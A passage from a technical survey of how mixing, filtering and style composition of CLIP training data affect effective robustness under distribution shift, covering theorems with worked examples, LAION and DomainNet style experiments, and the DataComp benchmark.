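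The published theorem has $(\rho/\xi)\sqrt{n/d}$ in place of $k$. The two are nearly equal when the training set is small relative to the noise and the number of dimensions. But the published expression grows without limit as $n$ increases, while $k$ cannot exceed 1 because noise in the test examples limits even a classifier that uses the exact $\theta$. Both versions give the same slope. Nguyen and colleagues also bound the error of the straight-line approximation, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size.

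The algorithm does not matter here partly because the model assumes that every algorithm finds $\theta$ on average and that algorithms differ only in how much noise they add. A training method that systematically favoured shapes over textures, for example, would have a different average direction and could have a different line.

### Why a mixture falls between its sources

Suppose a share $w$ of the training examples comes from source A and the rest from source B. The average of the pooled examples is then the weighted average of the two sources' directions:

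$$\bar\theta = w\,\theta_A + (1-w)\,\theta_B .$$

Averaging two separately trained classifiers with the same weights gives the same result, so input mixing and output mixing are equivalent in this model.

To find the mixture's slope, let $b_A$ be the inner product of $\theta_A$ with the reference direction, scaled to unit length and multiplied by $\rho_1$. Let $a_A$ be the corresponding quantity for the shifted test. Source A's slope is then $a_A/b_A$, source B's is $a_B/b_B$, and the mixture's is

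$$\frac{w\,a_A+(1-w)\,a_B}{w\,b_A+(1-w)\,b_B} = v\,\frac{a_A}{b_A}+(1-v)\,\frac{a_B}{b_B}, \qquad v=\frac{w\,b_A}{w\,b_A+(1-w)\,b_B}.$$

If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are both positive, $v$ lies between 0 and 1, so the mixture's slope is a weighted average of the two sources' slopes. It therefore lies between them, which is the result in Theorem 2.

Nguyen and colleagues prove the theorem differently, by showing that the slope only rises or only falls as the mixture changes from all A to all B. Their proof also needs $b_A$ and $b_B$ to be positive, although they do not state this. This condition fails only if models trained on one of the sources do worse than chance on the reference test, so the omission hardly matters for the six web sources.

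The weight $v$ depends on the source's $b$ as well as its share of the data. A source that is closely aligned with the reference test, or that has a strong class signal, has a large $b$ and pulls the mixture's line closer to its own line than its share would suggest. Mixing two sources in equal shares therefore need not give a slope halfway between theirs.

The formula does not include the total number of examples, so a fixed-budget mixture and a union with the same proportions have the same slope in this model. This is consistent with the nearly identical lines for the mixtures of YFCC and LAION with 15 million and 30 million examples.

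### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Nguyen and colleagues' paper. Only two dimensions carry signal. The reference test has direction $\theta_1=(1,0)$, and the shifted test has direction $\theta_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\rho_2=0.75\rho_1$. Source A has direction $(1,0)$, the same as the reference test. Source B has direction $(0.8,0.6)$, which is closer to the shifted test. Both sources have the same number of examples and the same amount of noise.

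Source A's cosines with the two tests are 1 and 0.6, so its slope is $0.75\times0.6=0.45$. Source B's cosines are 0.8 and 0.96, so its slope is $0.75\times0.96/0.8=0.90$. An equal mixture has the average direction $(0.9,0.3)$. Its inner products with the two test directions are 0.9 and 0.78, so its slope is $0.75\times0.78/0.9=0.65$. This is slightly below 0.675, the midpoint of the two sources' slopes, because source A's better alignment with the reference test gives its slope a weight of 0.56.

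Suppose source A's model has a probit accuracy of 1 on the reference test and $k$ is far below its maximum. Probit accuracy is then proportional to the inner product with the test direction and to the square root of the number of examples. The union has twice as many examples as the fixed-budget mixture, so both its probit accuracies are $\sqrt2$ times the mixture's.

| Training data | Slope | Reference accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
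|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.45 | 84 | 67 |
| Source B | 0.90 | 79 | 76 |
| Half of A and half of B | 0.65 | 82 | 72 |
| All of A and all of B | 0.65 | 90 | 80 |

The union is more accurate than either source on both tests, so someone with only these data should use all of them. But mixing dilutes its robustness. A model on source B's line with the same 90% reference accuracy would score about 87% on the shifted test, 7 points more than the union. Reaching that point would take about two and a half times as many examples from source B.

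The union's lead comes entirely from having more data. Suppose $\rho_1=2$, so that no model can exceed 97.7% on the reference test. With unlimited data, source A would score 97.7% on the reference test and 81.6% on the shifted test, source B 94.5% and 92.5%, and the union 97.1% and 89.1%. The union would then fall between the two sources on both tests, so in this example pooling beats both sources only when examples are scarce.

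### Filtering with a more robust model

Theorem 3 concerns a single noisy source and an existing model that is more robust than one trained on that source. The existing model scores each labelled example by the inner product of $y_i x_i$ with its weights, $\hat\theta_{\text{pre}}$. A filter then keeps each example with a probability that never decreases as the score rises, for instance by keeping every example that scores above a fixed threshold.

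The proof relies on the noise being Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. In directions perpendicular to $\hat\theta_{\text{pre}}$, the filter changes nothing, because the noise there is independent of the score. Along $\hat\theta_{\text{pre}}$, the filter favours high values and so raises the average. The filtered data therefore have the expected direction

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{filtered}}] = \theta_{\text{train}} + c\,\hat\theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad c>0.$$

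Filtering a source with a model is the same as mixing that source with an imaginary one that points in the filter model's direction. By Theorem 2, the new slope lies between those of the unfiltered source and the filter model. Filtering raises robustness, but not beyond that of the filter model.

In the example above, suppose the training noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and source A is filtered with a model that points exactly along source B. Keeping the highest-scoring half of the examples gives an average direction of about $(1.64,0.48)$ and raises the slope from 0.45 to 0.63. Keeping only the top tenth raises it to 0.71, still well below the filter model's 0.90.

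| Examples kept from source A | Slope | Reference accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 84 | 67 |
| Top half | 0.63 | 88 | 77 |
| Top tenth | 0.71 | 78 | 71 |

The mild filter improves accuracy on both tests even though it discards half the data. The strict filter gives a higher line, but it leaves too few examples, so accuracy on both tests is lower than with the mild filter. The filter that gives the most robustness therefore does not necessarily give the best model.

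Nguyen and colleagues developed the theorem with LAION in mind. LAION's similarity threshold of 0.3 resembles the theorem's filters, with OpenAI's CLIP model as the existing model and the caption in place of the label. The comparison is loose because the theorem's score is an inner product, while LAION's is a cosine, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors.

The theorem also assumes that OpenAI's CLIP model lies on a steeper line than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data, which the researchers had not tested. They present the result as theoretical evidence that such filtering can help, not as a full justification of LAION's procedure. If the assumption is false for some test set, the same algebra predicts that filtering will lower robustness on that set, so one filter could improve robustness on sketches but reduce it on household objects.

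Filtering can also help without a more robust model. In *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) analyse a linear version of CLIP in which a fraction $\eta$ of images have the right caption and the rest have random ones. They train a teacher on half of the noisy data, use it to score the other half, and train a new model on the pairs that score above a threshold.

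Without filtering, the error is proportional to $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$. The mismatched pairs cancel out on average, which shrinks the signal to a fraction $\eta$ but leaves the random error at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the best threshold, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$, as if the filter had kept only the matched pairs. If a quarter of the captions are right ($\eta = 1/4$), filtering cuts the error from $4/\sqrt{n}$ to $2/\sqrt{n}$, apart from constant factors. Without a filter, reaching the same error would take four times as many pairs. When $\eta$ is very small, the bound no longer depends on $\eta$, because some mismatched pairs agree by chance and still carry useful signal. For the teacher to learn something, $n$ must be at least of the order of $1/\eta^2$.

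Pareek and colleagues measure how well the encoders recover the features that images and captions share, not their robustness. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, random mismatches would shorten $\theta$ to $\eta\theta$ without changing its direction, so removing them would move a model along its trend line without changing the line's slope. This fits the earlier comparison of CC-12M and LAION, which had very different mismatch rates but similar robustness. CLIP-score filtering could therefore have two separate benefits. Removing wrong captions would make training more efficient, and favouring the kinds of pairs that a robust model scores highly would change the trend line.

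### Where the assumptions matter

Linear CLIP models behave much like an average of labelled examples. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the score of an image $x$ for one class minus its score for the other is $x^{\top}C(p_+-p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the class-name captions and $C$ is the matrix of average feature products. Pooling two sources averages their matrices, and so averages the classifier weights $C(p_+-p_-)$. The algebra of Theorem 2 therefore still applies, as long as the encoders are linear and there are only two classes.

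With more classes, a mixture can produce a more robust model than either source. Suppose a test has equal numbers of cat-or-dog and car-or-lorry questions. Source A has drawings only of animals, source B has drawings only of vehicles, and both have photographs of everything. When tested on drawings, a model trained on one source gets 90% on the kind of question its source has drawings for and 50% on the other, an average of 70%. A mixture of the same total size has half as many drawings of each kind, which halves the probit accuracy from 1.28 to 0.64, or 74% on both kinds of question. If all three models do equally well on photographs, the mixture's model is 4 points more robust than the other two.

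The gain arises because probit accuracy has diminishing returns, so the first half of the animal drawings raises it more than the second half does. Web sources cover different things, so some such effect is plausible. In the six-source experiment, however, it was too weak for the mixture to match the best source on any of the shifts.

Equal noise in every direction is another essential assumption. In source A, for example, cows might stand on grass and camels on sand, and the other way round in source B. If the first coordinate represents the animal and the second the background, the sources have directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and an equal mixture has direction $(1,0)$, which ignores the background. The animal coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both tests. Backgrounds are plain in the reference test and vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 in the shifted test.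 With ample data, a model trained on either source alone gets 84% on the reference test and 67% on the shifted one, while a model trained on the mixture gets 84% on both. Theorem 2 does not apply because the shifted test has more noise in the background coordinate than in the animal coordinate.

Noise can also destroy the trend lines when it affects some dimensions more than others. Miller and colleagues simulated data with 500 dimensions, a few of which had very little noise. Classifiers that relied heavily on those few dimensions did well on the original test. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to every dimension, those classifiers lost much of their advantage, and the points no longer fell on a line. The effect was similar with real images from CIFAR-10, where accuracy before and after the shift was much more closely related when the added noise had the same structure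 as the images' own variation than when it was uniform noise of similar strength.

The model also gives each source just one direction, although LAION contains photographs, drawings and product pictures. If each of these had its own direction, a carefully chosen subset of a source could have a steeper slope than the whole. Combining such subsets from two sources could produce a model more robust than one trained on all of either source. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting individual samples or subsets this way in future work. Theorem 2 would still hold for the subsets, since each would count as a separate source.

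A linear classifier uses the same weights for every image, but a neural network can in principle detect that an image is a drawing and rely on features suited to drawings, without changing how it treats photographs. The line shifts smoothly in the YFCC and LAION mixtures, as the linear model also predicts, which suggests that CLIP models of that size did little of this.

It is harder to check whether the lines meet at a common point, because chance accuracy is 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.5% on ImageNet-R, far below the 10% ImageNet accuracy where the observed trends begin. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that models near chance might behave differently. If the real lines meet elsewhere or cross, the slope alone does not determine which source gives the more robust model.

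Even under all the theory's assumptions, training on a mixture can give higher accuracy than training on the same amount of data from either source alone. If the two sources' directions are perpendicular and the shifted test lies halfway between them, each source has a cosine of 0.71 with the test, and an equal mixture has a cosine of 1. With $\rho_2=1$ and unlimited data, accuracy on the shifted test rises from 76% to 84%. The mixture's reference accuracy changes as well, so its slope still lies between the two sources' slopes, and Theorem 2 still rules out a gain in robustness.

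### Later theories in which mixing helps

Several later papers examine when mixed training data reduce error. They do not analyse trend lines, so they complement Theorem 2 without contradicting it.

The most detailed is by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* They study regression, which predicts a number from many features. A target dataset and an auxiliary dataset follow the same underlying rule, but their features vary by different amounts. The variance of feature $j$ is $j^{-\alpha_1}$ in the target data and $j^{-\alpha_2}$ in the auxiliary data. If $\alpha_2$ is smaller, the later features, which vary little in the target data, are easier to learn from the auxiliary data. With $n$ target examples and $n_2$ auxiliary ones, the information about feature $j$, adjusted for its importance in the target data, is roughly

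$$n + n_2\,j^{\delta}, \qquad \delta=\alpha_1-\alpha_2 .$$

When $\delta=2$ and there are 10,000 target examples and 1,600 auxiliary ones, the target data supply 10,000 units of information about every feature. The auxiliary data supply 1,600 units about the first feature but 160,000 about the tenth. The target data are therefore better for learning the common features, and the auxiliary data are better for the rare ones.

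Let the auxiliary dataset grow as $n_2=n^{\gamma}$. Wu and colleagues prove that the best achievable error falls at a faster rate with both datasets than with either alone exactly when

$$\delta>1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{\delta}{1+2s}<\gamma<1,$$

where a larger $s$ means that the later features matter less to the answer. If $\gamma$ is too small, the auxiliary data teach only what the target data have already taught. If it is 1 or more, the target data no longer improve the rate.

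One of the simulations has $\delta=2$ and $s=1.7$, for which the lower limit on $\gamma$ is about 0.55. With $\gamma=0.8$, the theorem implies that a tenfold increase in $n$ divides the error by about 5.9 using the target data alone, 6.3 using the auxiliary data alone and 7.9 using both. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, achieves the faster rate.

The two theories make different assumptions about the sources. In Nguyen and colleagues' theory, the sources have different directions, which the classifier averages. Wu and colleagues assume that the same rule is correct for both datasets and that each supplies information the other lacks. Web sources probably fit both descriptions in part. RedCaps and Shutterstock largely use "broom" for the same objects, but they show brooms in different settings and styles. The regression theory suggests that combining them could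 reduce error on sketches. But if error on ImageNet also fell, the mixture could still lie on a lower line than Shutterstock.

Wu and colleagues also trained language models with 81.5 million parameters on text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, a mixture of six other kinds of text, or both. When the amount of other text grew as the 1.25th power of the amount of StackExchange text, loss on StackExchange fell faster with both than with either alone. Powers of 0.75 and 1.75 did not noticeably improve the rate. The theory also predicts a gain only in a middle range of powers, but in the theory that range lies below 1.

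Data unlike the test data can be better for training. In the regression model with equal dataset sizes, the auxiliary data alone give a faster rate than the target data whenever $\delta$ is positive, because they contain more information about the rare features. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves the stronger result that some classes are learnable from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. The cosine in Theorem 1 measures only similarity to the test, so it leaves out this reason a source can be useful.

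*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a proof that training on several sources gives a tighter bound on error than training on each alone. The proof holds if the sources are similar enough and the model has enough capacity. Similar sources would have similar trend lines in the linear model, so pooling them would add data with little dilution.

The slope in Theorem 2 changes smoothly with a source's share of the mixture, but a learner of limited size can switch abruptly from neglecting a source to learning it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) analyses the best possible learner of limited size on a mixture of two unrelated sources, and derives conditions under which its loss on one of them is very low or very high. The CLIP mixtures of YFCC and LAION showed no abrupt change, but these sources were far from unrelated,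 since they had many objects and scenes in common.

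## Experiments that control image style instead of source

Each web source contains many image styles, so mixing YFCC with LAION changed the share of drawings as well as the objects, captions and selection rules. Any of these changes could have moved the trend line. Two later research groups mixed data by image style instead. One sorted LAION into photographs and renditions. The other added labelled drawings and paintings to a set of photographs and controlled which classes appeared in which style.

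### Sorting LAION by style

The earlier study that removed near-copies of the test images from LAION left most of the dataset's other drawings in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which shares five authors with that study, removed the whole style from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M.

One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine surface detail counted as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Collages, tattoos on a clearly visible hand, and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93% of them.

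The researchers then used 13,000 of the labelled images to train style classifiers on top of an existing CLIP model. They cared more about clean datasets than complete ones, so they set thresholds at which 98% of the selected validation images were classified correctly. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. The researchers ran the classifiers on all of LAION-200M to create LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

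| Share of images (%) | Photographs | Ambiguous | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M, strict thresholds | 28.4 | 63.7 | 7.9 |
| LAION-200M, default thresholds | 60.7 | 25.4 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet training set, strict | 36.0 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet training set, default | 89.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| LAION-200M without near-copies, strict | 29.6 | 64.0 | 6.4 |
| LAION-200M without near-copies, default | 63.0 | 25.2 | 11.8 |

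At least 7.9% of LAION-200M therefore consists of renditions, which is 12 to 20 times ImageNet's share, depending on the thresholds. Removing the near-copies lowered the strict figure only to 6.4%, leaving about 12 million renditions for the model to learn from.

The test sets also mixed styles. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the researchers labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. They used the strict classifiers to make clean versions of ImageNet, its shifted test sets and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. The clean ImageNet-R keeps 15,847 of the original 30,000 images.

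### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 4 to 57 million pairs from LAION-Natural, and compared each with a model trained on a random LAION-200M sample of the same size. All the models used a ViT-B/32 image encoder, which is a transformer, whereas the six-source study used a ResNet-50. The ratio of the photographs-only model's accuracy to the other model's was around 1 or higher on the clean photographic tests, but only about 0.4 on most of the clean rendition tests. The ratio hardly changed between 4 and 57 million pairs, so training on more photographs did not close the gap.

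At the largest size, they also replaced some of the photographs with renditions. The table gives average accuracies over five photographic test sets and seven rendition test sets.

| Training data, 57 million pairs (accuracy in %) | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, clean tests | Renditions, clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
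| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION-200M sample | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The photographs-only model scores 4 points higher on the original rendition tests than on the clean ones, probably because the original tests include some photographs. The clean tests are also biased, because the same classifiers selected the training and test images, which favours models trained on sorted data. The mixture with 13 million renditions beats the random sample by 2.0 and 1.2 points on the clean tests but scores slightly lower on both original tests. Sorting LAION and recombining the parts therefore brought no clear gain over unsorted LAION.

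The trend lines show the same split. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A taken together, models trained on any of these LAION subsets had similar effective robustness. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, their lines were far apart, and the photographs-only models were lowest, much closer to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution but had not identified which property mattered. Much of its robustness to drawings and paintings comes from having such images in the training data.

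This is the best evidence so far that LAION outperforms YFCC on ImageNet-R because of the renditions in its data. It does not help explain RedCaps' lead on ObjectNet, because removing renditions hardly affected performance on ObjectNet.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested CLIP on 33 datasets and found that, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, it did worse on datasets that were less like ImageNet. This is consistent with CLIP depending on familiar styles, but it is weaker evidence because the experiment did not change CLIP's original web data.

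The sorting experiment does not isolate style completely. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects in the two datasets, and they expect the mix of object classes to differ. The captions differ too, so a model trained on LAION-Natural sees fewer mentions of sketches or cartoons. The model's high accuracy on photographs makes it unlikely that it failed to learn the classes. The researchers also left out the ambiguous images, and they suspect that pictures combining both styles help a great deal. This might explain why a model trained on the random sample did about as well on renditions as one trained on the mixture with 13 million renditions, although the random sample probably contained only 4.5 to 8 million clear ones.

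### High accuracy with interpolated robustness

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered scores on the clean photographic tests by less than a point and raised scores on renditions by 23 points. Adding more data of one kind has diminishing returns. The training set still contained 44 million photographs, so the ones removed would have added little new information. Scores on renditions rose so much because the training set had previously lacked clear examples of that style.

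Yet Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the effective robustness of such mixtures as falling between that of the two styles, in line with Nguyen and colleagues. The invented numbers below show how this is compatible with the mixture's high accuracy.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on drawings (%) | Ordinary ImageNet model's accuracy on drawings (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
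|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Drawings | 20 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
| Both | 39 | 41 | 14 | 27 |

The model trained on drawings has the highest effective robustness, largely because it is poor at recognising photographs. An ordinary classifier with 20% accuracy on ImageNet would be almost useless on drawings, so this model's 38% accuracy on them is far above expectation. The mixed model recognises more drawings, but its much higher ImageNet accuracy also raises the accuracy expected on drawings, so its effective robustness is 6 points lower.

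### The best ratio of renditions to photographs

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the ratio of renditions to photographs at several fixed dataset sizes. They plotted average accuracy on photographs against average accuracy on renditions and treated the point furthest from the origin as the best. This criterion gives the two kinds of test equal importance, so someone who expected to classify only photographs would choose a different ratio.

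*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* gives two different ranges for the best ratio of renditions to photographs. The text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, but the plot's caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, and the published 2025 version keeps both. The runs with 57 million pairs don't show which range is right. Increasing the renditions from 13 to 16 million changed the ratio from about 1:3.4 to 1:2.6 and increased the clean-test result's distance from the origin from 56.4 to 57.1, which is consistent with either range. Only 16 million renditions were available, so the largest possible equal mixture has about 32 million pairs.

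The two ranges overlap only at equal parts renditions and photographs. Both require a larger share of renditions than LAION has. By the classifiers' counts, LAION-200M contains one rendition for every 3.6 to 4.4 photographs.

The researchers also added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Photographs evidently teach features that also help with renditions, but inefficiently, since a small number of renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did. The added renditions raised accuracy on photographs slightly, and the benefit soon faded.

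### Adding styles while controlling the classes

LAION-Rendition combines all non-photographic styles, so it cannot show whether cartoons and paintings help a model recognise sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They started with ImageNet-Captions and photographs from DomainNet, then added images from DomainNet's five other styles. DomainNet has no captions, so they wrote simple ones from templates. Half named the style, as in "a sketch of a lion", and half used a neutral word such as "image".

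They set aside 15 classes for testing, including lion, pizza, barn and saxophone. To test on sketches, they showed each model sketches of these 15 classes and had it choose among all 345 DomainNet class names. There were four main training sets:

- photographs alone, or nearly so;
- photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches;
- photographs and sketches of the other 330 classes;
- photographs, the four other styles, and sketches of the other 330 classes.

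Every training set included photographs of all the classes, and the sets for a given test style were similar in size. Another model also trained on sketches of the 15 test classes, to show what accuracy was possible. The researchers repeated this for each style, with three training runs per set.

| Accuracy on the 15 test classes (%) | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
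| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| As above, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles to the training photographs raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. This closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the test classes. Accuracy on clipart rose by 7 points in the same way. Accuracy on paintings did not improve, perhaps because paintings keep much of the detail of photographs, and training on photographs alone already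 gave 34%.

Kempf and colleagues also added the styles one at a time. Adding clipart or paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while adding infographics or doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it. For accuracy on clipart, sketches and doodles were the most useful styles to add first. But once sketches were in the training data, adding doodles helped less, and after paintings had been added too, doodles slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that models learn similar features from sketches and doodles, since both are mostly outlines without colour. A new style is therefore useful if it resembles the test style and provides features that the existing data do not.

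Images in other styles could not fully replace examples in the test style. The researchers added sketches of the 15 test classes in steps, from 5% to 100% of those available. Accuracy rose roughly linearly and was highest with all the sketches.

### When partial coverage of a style hurts

Surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 classes to the training data did not help a model recognise sketches of the other 15. When the rest of the data was only photographs, accuracy stayed at about 19%. When it also included the other styles, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, a decrease close to the variation between training runs.

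Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training belongs to one of 330 classes, a model can learn that sketches always belong to those classes, and then misclassify a sketched lion as one of them. To test this, the researchers replaced the sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose to 36.9%. Accuracy also generally improved when they kept the ImageNet-Sketch images and gradually removed sketches of the 330 classes.

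Sketches of unrelated objects therefore help, as long as they do not lead the model to associate the sketch style with competing answers. The researchers suggest that this may also explain why removing near-copies from LAION did so little damage, since the remaining drawings resemble those in the 36.9% condition. Other properties of LAION could have had the same effect.

Because of the shortcut, the effect of adding a web source can depend on what its drawings show as well as how many there are. For example, adding a site that has drawings of cartoon animals but none of furniture might make a model worse at recognising a sketched chair. No experiment on the six web sources tested for this.

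### Why quickdraw fails

The clearest failure was on Quickdraw doodles. A model trained on doodles of 330 classes, along with photographs and all the other styles, correctly classified 51% of doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 test classes. It had learned to recognise particular doodles without connecting them to images of the same objects in other styles.

One possible explanation was that captions such as "a doodle of a lion" encouraged the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures of lions. The image vectors for doodles did form a separate group. When Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with only neutral captions, the doodles' vectors moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

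The researchers then examined the image encoder. For each class in each style, they identified the 10% of neurons in every layer that most influenced the model's score for the class. They linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. This produced a graph, or "circuit", for each class and style, such as lions in doodles, which they compared with the circuits for the same class in other styles. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, doodles averaged 0.218 and the other styles 0.268. Doodles also shared fewer of the important neurons, and their intermediate representations were less like those of other styles.

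The researchers also compared the features that mattered most for each class across styles, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's vectors into more interpretable features. Consistent with the earlier result, these features overlapped more between styles in models trained on more styles, by 7 percentage points for clipart and 4 for sketches.

They conclude that a model must process different styles through shared features to transfer what it learns about a class from one style to another. The evidence is correlational, because they did not force a model to share features and then measure its accuracy. The difference in circuit similarity is also modest compared with the large drop in accuracy. Still, shared features would explain why training on diverse styles helps with some new styles more than others. Paintings and clipart have enough in common with sketches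 for a model to process them through the same features, but a doodle of a few lines may not.

### CLIP and supervised classifiers on the same mixtures

Kempf and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on these mixtures. Fang and colleagues had found CLIP no more robust than classifiers trained on the same ImageNet-Captions images, but nearly all of those images were photographs. The table gives CLIP's accuracy minus the classifier's.

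| CLIP's lead on the 15 test classes (points) | Clipart | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Photographs and other styles | −3.4 | −1.9 | −5.3 | 2.7 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 3.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 2.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Adding the other styles also helped the classifiers, raising their accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%, about as large a gain as CLIP's. The benefit of diverse styles therefore does not depend on training with captions.

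The researchers describe CLIP as consistently slightly more robust than the classifiers, and its lead is clearest when the training data include some classes in the test style. But when the test style was missing and the others were present, the classifiers were more accurate on every style except sketches, with a lead of 0.9 points on infographics. The researchers suggest that richer captions explain CLIP's lead, but this fits the results only partly. The DomainNet captions were templates with little more than a class name and sometimes a style, so any richness came from the Flickr text in the base dataset. Captions that name the style might also help CLIP separate "sketch" from "lion", whereas class labels don't include the style.

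The comparison is consistent with Fang and colleagues' main conclusion. Training on images in several styles instead of photographs added 11 to 12 points on sketches for both CLIP and the classifier, while the two models differed by 3 to 5 points when trained on the same set.

### What controlled mixtures imply for dilution

The style experiments are compatible with the dilution finding, but they show that mixing can still be worthwhile. If one dataset has no renditions and the other does, a mixture can gain more than 20 points on renditions and lose less than one on photographs. YFCC and LAION were a much less favourable pair because LAION already had renditions. Replacing half of LAION with YFCC's Flickr photographs mostly reduced the share of images that had made LAION-trained models robust to drawings.

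Adding other styles can lower even plain accuracy when the training data already cover the test style. Kempf and colleagues trained some models on photographs and images of all the classes in the test style. To add the four other styles without increasing the total size of the training set, they removed some of those images. Accuracy on the 15 test classes fell in every style, from 50.3% to 44.3% on sketches and from 37.2% to 36.6% on clipart. When the training set had no sketches to remove, adding the same four styles raised accuracy on sketches by 11 points.

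The gains on styles absent from the training data are also consistent with the claim that a mixture's line falls between those of its sources. Kempf and colleagues found that models trained on photographs plus other styles had higher effective robustness than models trained on photographs alone, but they did not train a model only on the other styles (clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles). Such a model might have been less accurate overall but on a still higher line for sketches, which would put the mixture's line between those of its two sources.

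Adding new styles is also likely to improve accuracy less for typical web sources than for a collection of photographs. When the researchers used CC-12M as the base dataset, adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 51.2%, a gain of 3 points, compared with 11 for the photographs. They note that CC-12M already contains many sketches and clipart images, and that the DomainNet images were a smaller share of the larger dataset. Both reasons also apply when large web sources are combined. A new source may add little if the existing data already has the same styles, and a source with a missing style has to supply enough images in that style to make up a useful share of the total.

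## Evidence from larger training runs and data competitions

The experiments that revealed dilution used at most about 30 million image-text pairs per model. Later groups have trained on billions of pairs, but most report only accuracy, not trend lines. The main exception is DataComp, a 2023 benchmark that includes a trend-line plot and reports accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted test sets for models trained on many different datasets. These results are detailed enough to estimate how robust the models trained on each dataset are.

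### How DataComp compares datasets

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) fixes the model and training code and lets participants choose the data, whereas machine-learning benchmarks usually fix the data and let researchers compete on algorithms. The team collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images, and blurred faces. Participants can filter this pool or bring data from elsewhere, at any of four scales.

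| Scale | Image encoder | Pairs in the pool, and pairs processed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | ViT-B/32 | 12.8 million |
| Medium | ViT-B/32 | 128 million |
| Large | ViT-B/16 | 1.28 billion |
| Xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion |

A participant who keeps a third of the pool trains on each pair about three times, so total compute stays the same. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, doubling the data also doubled the amount of training by default. Moderate repetition reduces accuracy only slightly. At the large scale, training on a random tenth of the pool gave 42.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 45.9% for the whole pool, but a random hundredth gave only 13.5%.

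The published tables average accuracy over six shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. This average could hide a loss on household objects when accuracy on sketches improves.

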